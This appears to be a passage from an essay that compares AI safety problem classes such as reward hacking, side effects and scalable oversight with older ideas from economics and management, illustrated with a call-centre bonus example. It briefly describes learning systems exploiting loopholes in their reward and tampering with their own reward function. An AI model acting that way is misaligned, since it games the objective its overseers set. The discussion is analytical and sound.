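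A deeper objection is that values can't be wrong in the way a prediction can. When a sepsis model fails at a new hospital, doctors can compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. If a person's values change in an unfamiliar situation, there may be no independent standard for calling the new ones mistaken. Economists have a similar dispute about addiction, in which some hold that a person who takes drugs must prefer to take them.

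Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty with a weaker version of the idea, which is to ask people whether they still endorse a choice after more time, more information and a chance to hear objections. If most people regret what they chose in an unfamiliar situation, their first answers make a poor reward signal, whatever their true values are. This test wouldn't help with arguments so persuasive that people never change their minds afterwards.

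### Which classes carry over

Most of the five problems had a close relative in an older field.

| Class | Older idea | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Goodhart's law; Campbell's law, a similar idea often applied to school tests | Well, if someone can establish what the rule was for |
| Side effects | Externalities | Well for companies, but one person's side effect may be another's goal |
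| Scalable oversight | Moral hazard and monitoring costs | Well, but people may work worse if they feel distrusted |
| Safe exploration | Pilot schemes | Partly, since people may behave differently when they know they are in a trial |
| Distributional shift | Evolutionary mismatch; the Lucas critique, which holds that past economic patterns may change when a government relies on them | Well for rules and habits, but doubtfully for values |

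Applying the classes to people works least well when an analyst treats them as if they had been trained on the score. A reinforcement learning system that finds a loophole tends to use it more, but a person may notice the same loophole and ignore it. Sempere and Lawsen observe that forecasters disapprove of people who pursue their scores at others' expense, and that most forecasters would soon get bored of copying the crowd. A flawed scoring formula is therefore weaker evidence of bad behaviour in people than in a trained system.

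A scoring formula can distort results even if nobody tries to exploit it. People who happen to make bold forecasts may rise to the top, and others may conclude from the scores that bold forecasts are better. An analyst who interviews forecasters and finds no cheating should still check who wins and how forecasters' habits have changed.

People also have aims that are not part of any formula, such as pride in their work or the hope of a better job. These aims can protect a company from a bad target, but a large bonus may weaken that protection by making the work seem to be only about money. An analyst may therefore need to look beyond the official score, because the objective that explains an employee's behaviour may be a promotion that nobody wrote into the bonus scheme.

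People can also contest the rules they are under. Employees can complain or resign, and citizens can sue or vote. Unlike a reward function, their objections provide evidence about whether the rule is a good one, although people may object to a good rule because it costs them money. Engineers would call it tampering if a learning system changed its own reward, but people who campaign to change a tax law are taking part in politics. Whether their influence is legitimate depends on questions about power and consent that the five problems don't address.

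The borrowed classes mainly help to separate causes that managers often group together as bad incentives. Suppose a call centre pays staff for short calls, and customers become less satisfied. Staff may be hanging up on people with difficult problems, which is reward hacking. They may be solving the problems quickly but leaving the paperwork to another department, which is a side effect. The manager may know how to recognise a good call but have time to listen to only one in 500. Or the company may have launched a new product that the staff never learned about. Changing the bonus could help in the first two cases. More targeted checks would help in the third, and training in the fourth.

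The older ideas remain better for deciding how strong the bonus should be, how much to spend on checks, and whose interests to consider. *Building less-flawed metrics* adds that the organisation may be confused about its goal, a possibility the manager should consider before any of these repairs. If one director wants short calls to save money and another wants long ones to keep customers, no formula can satisfy both until they agree on what the call centre is for.
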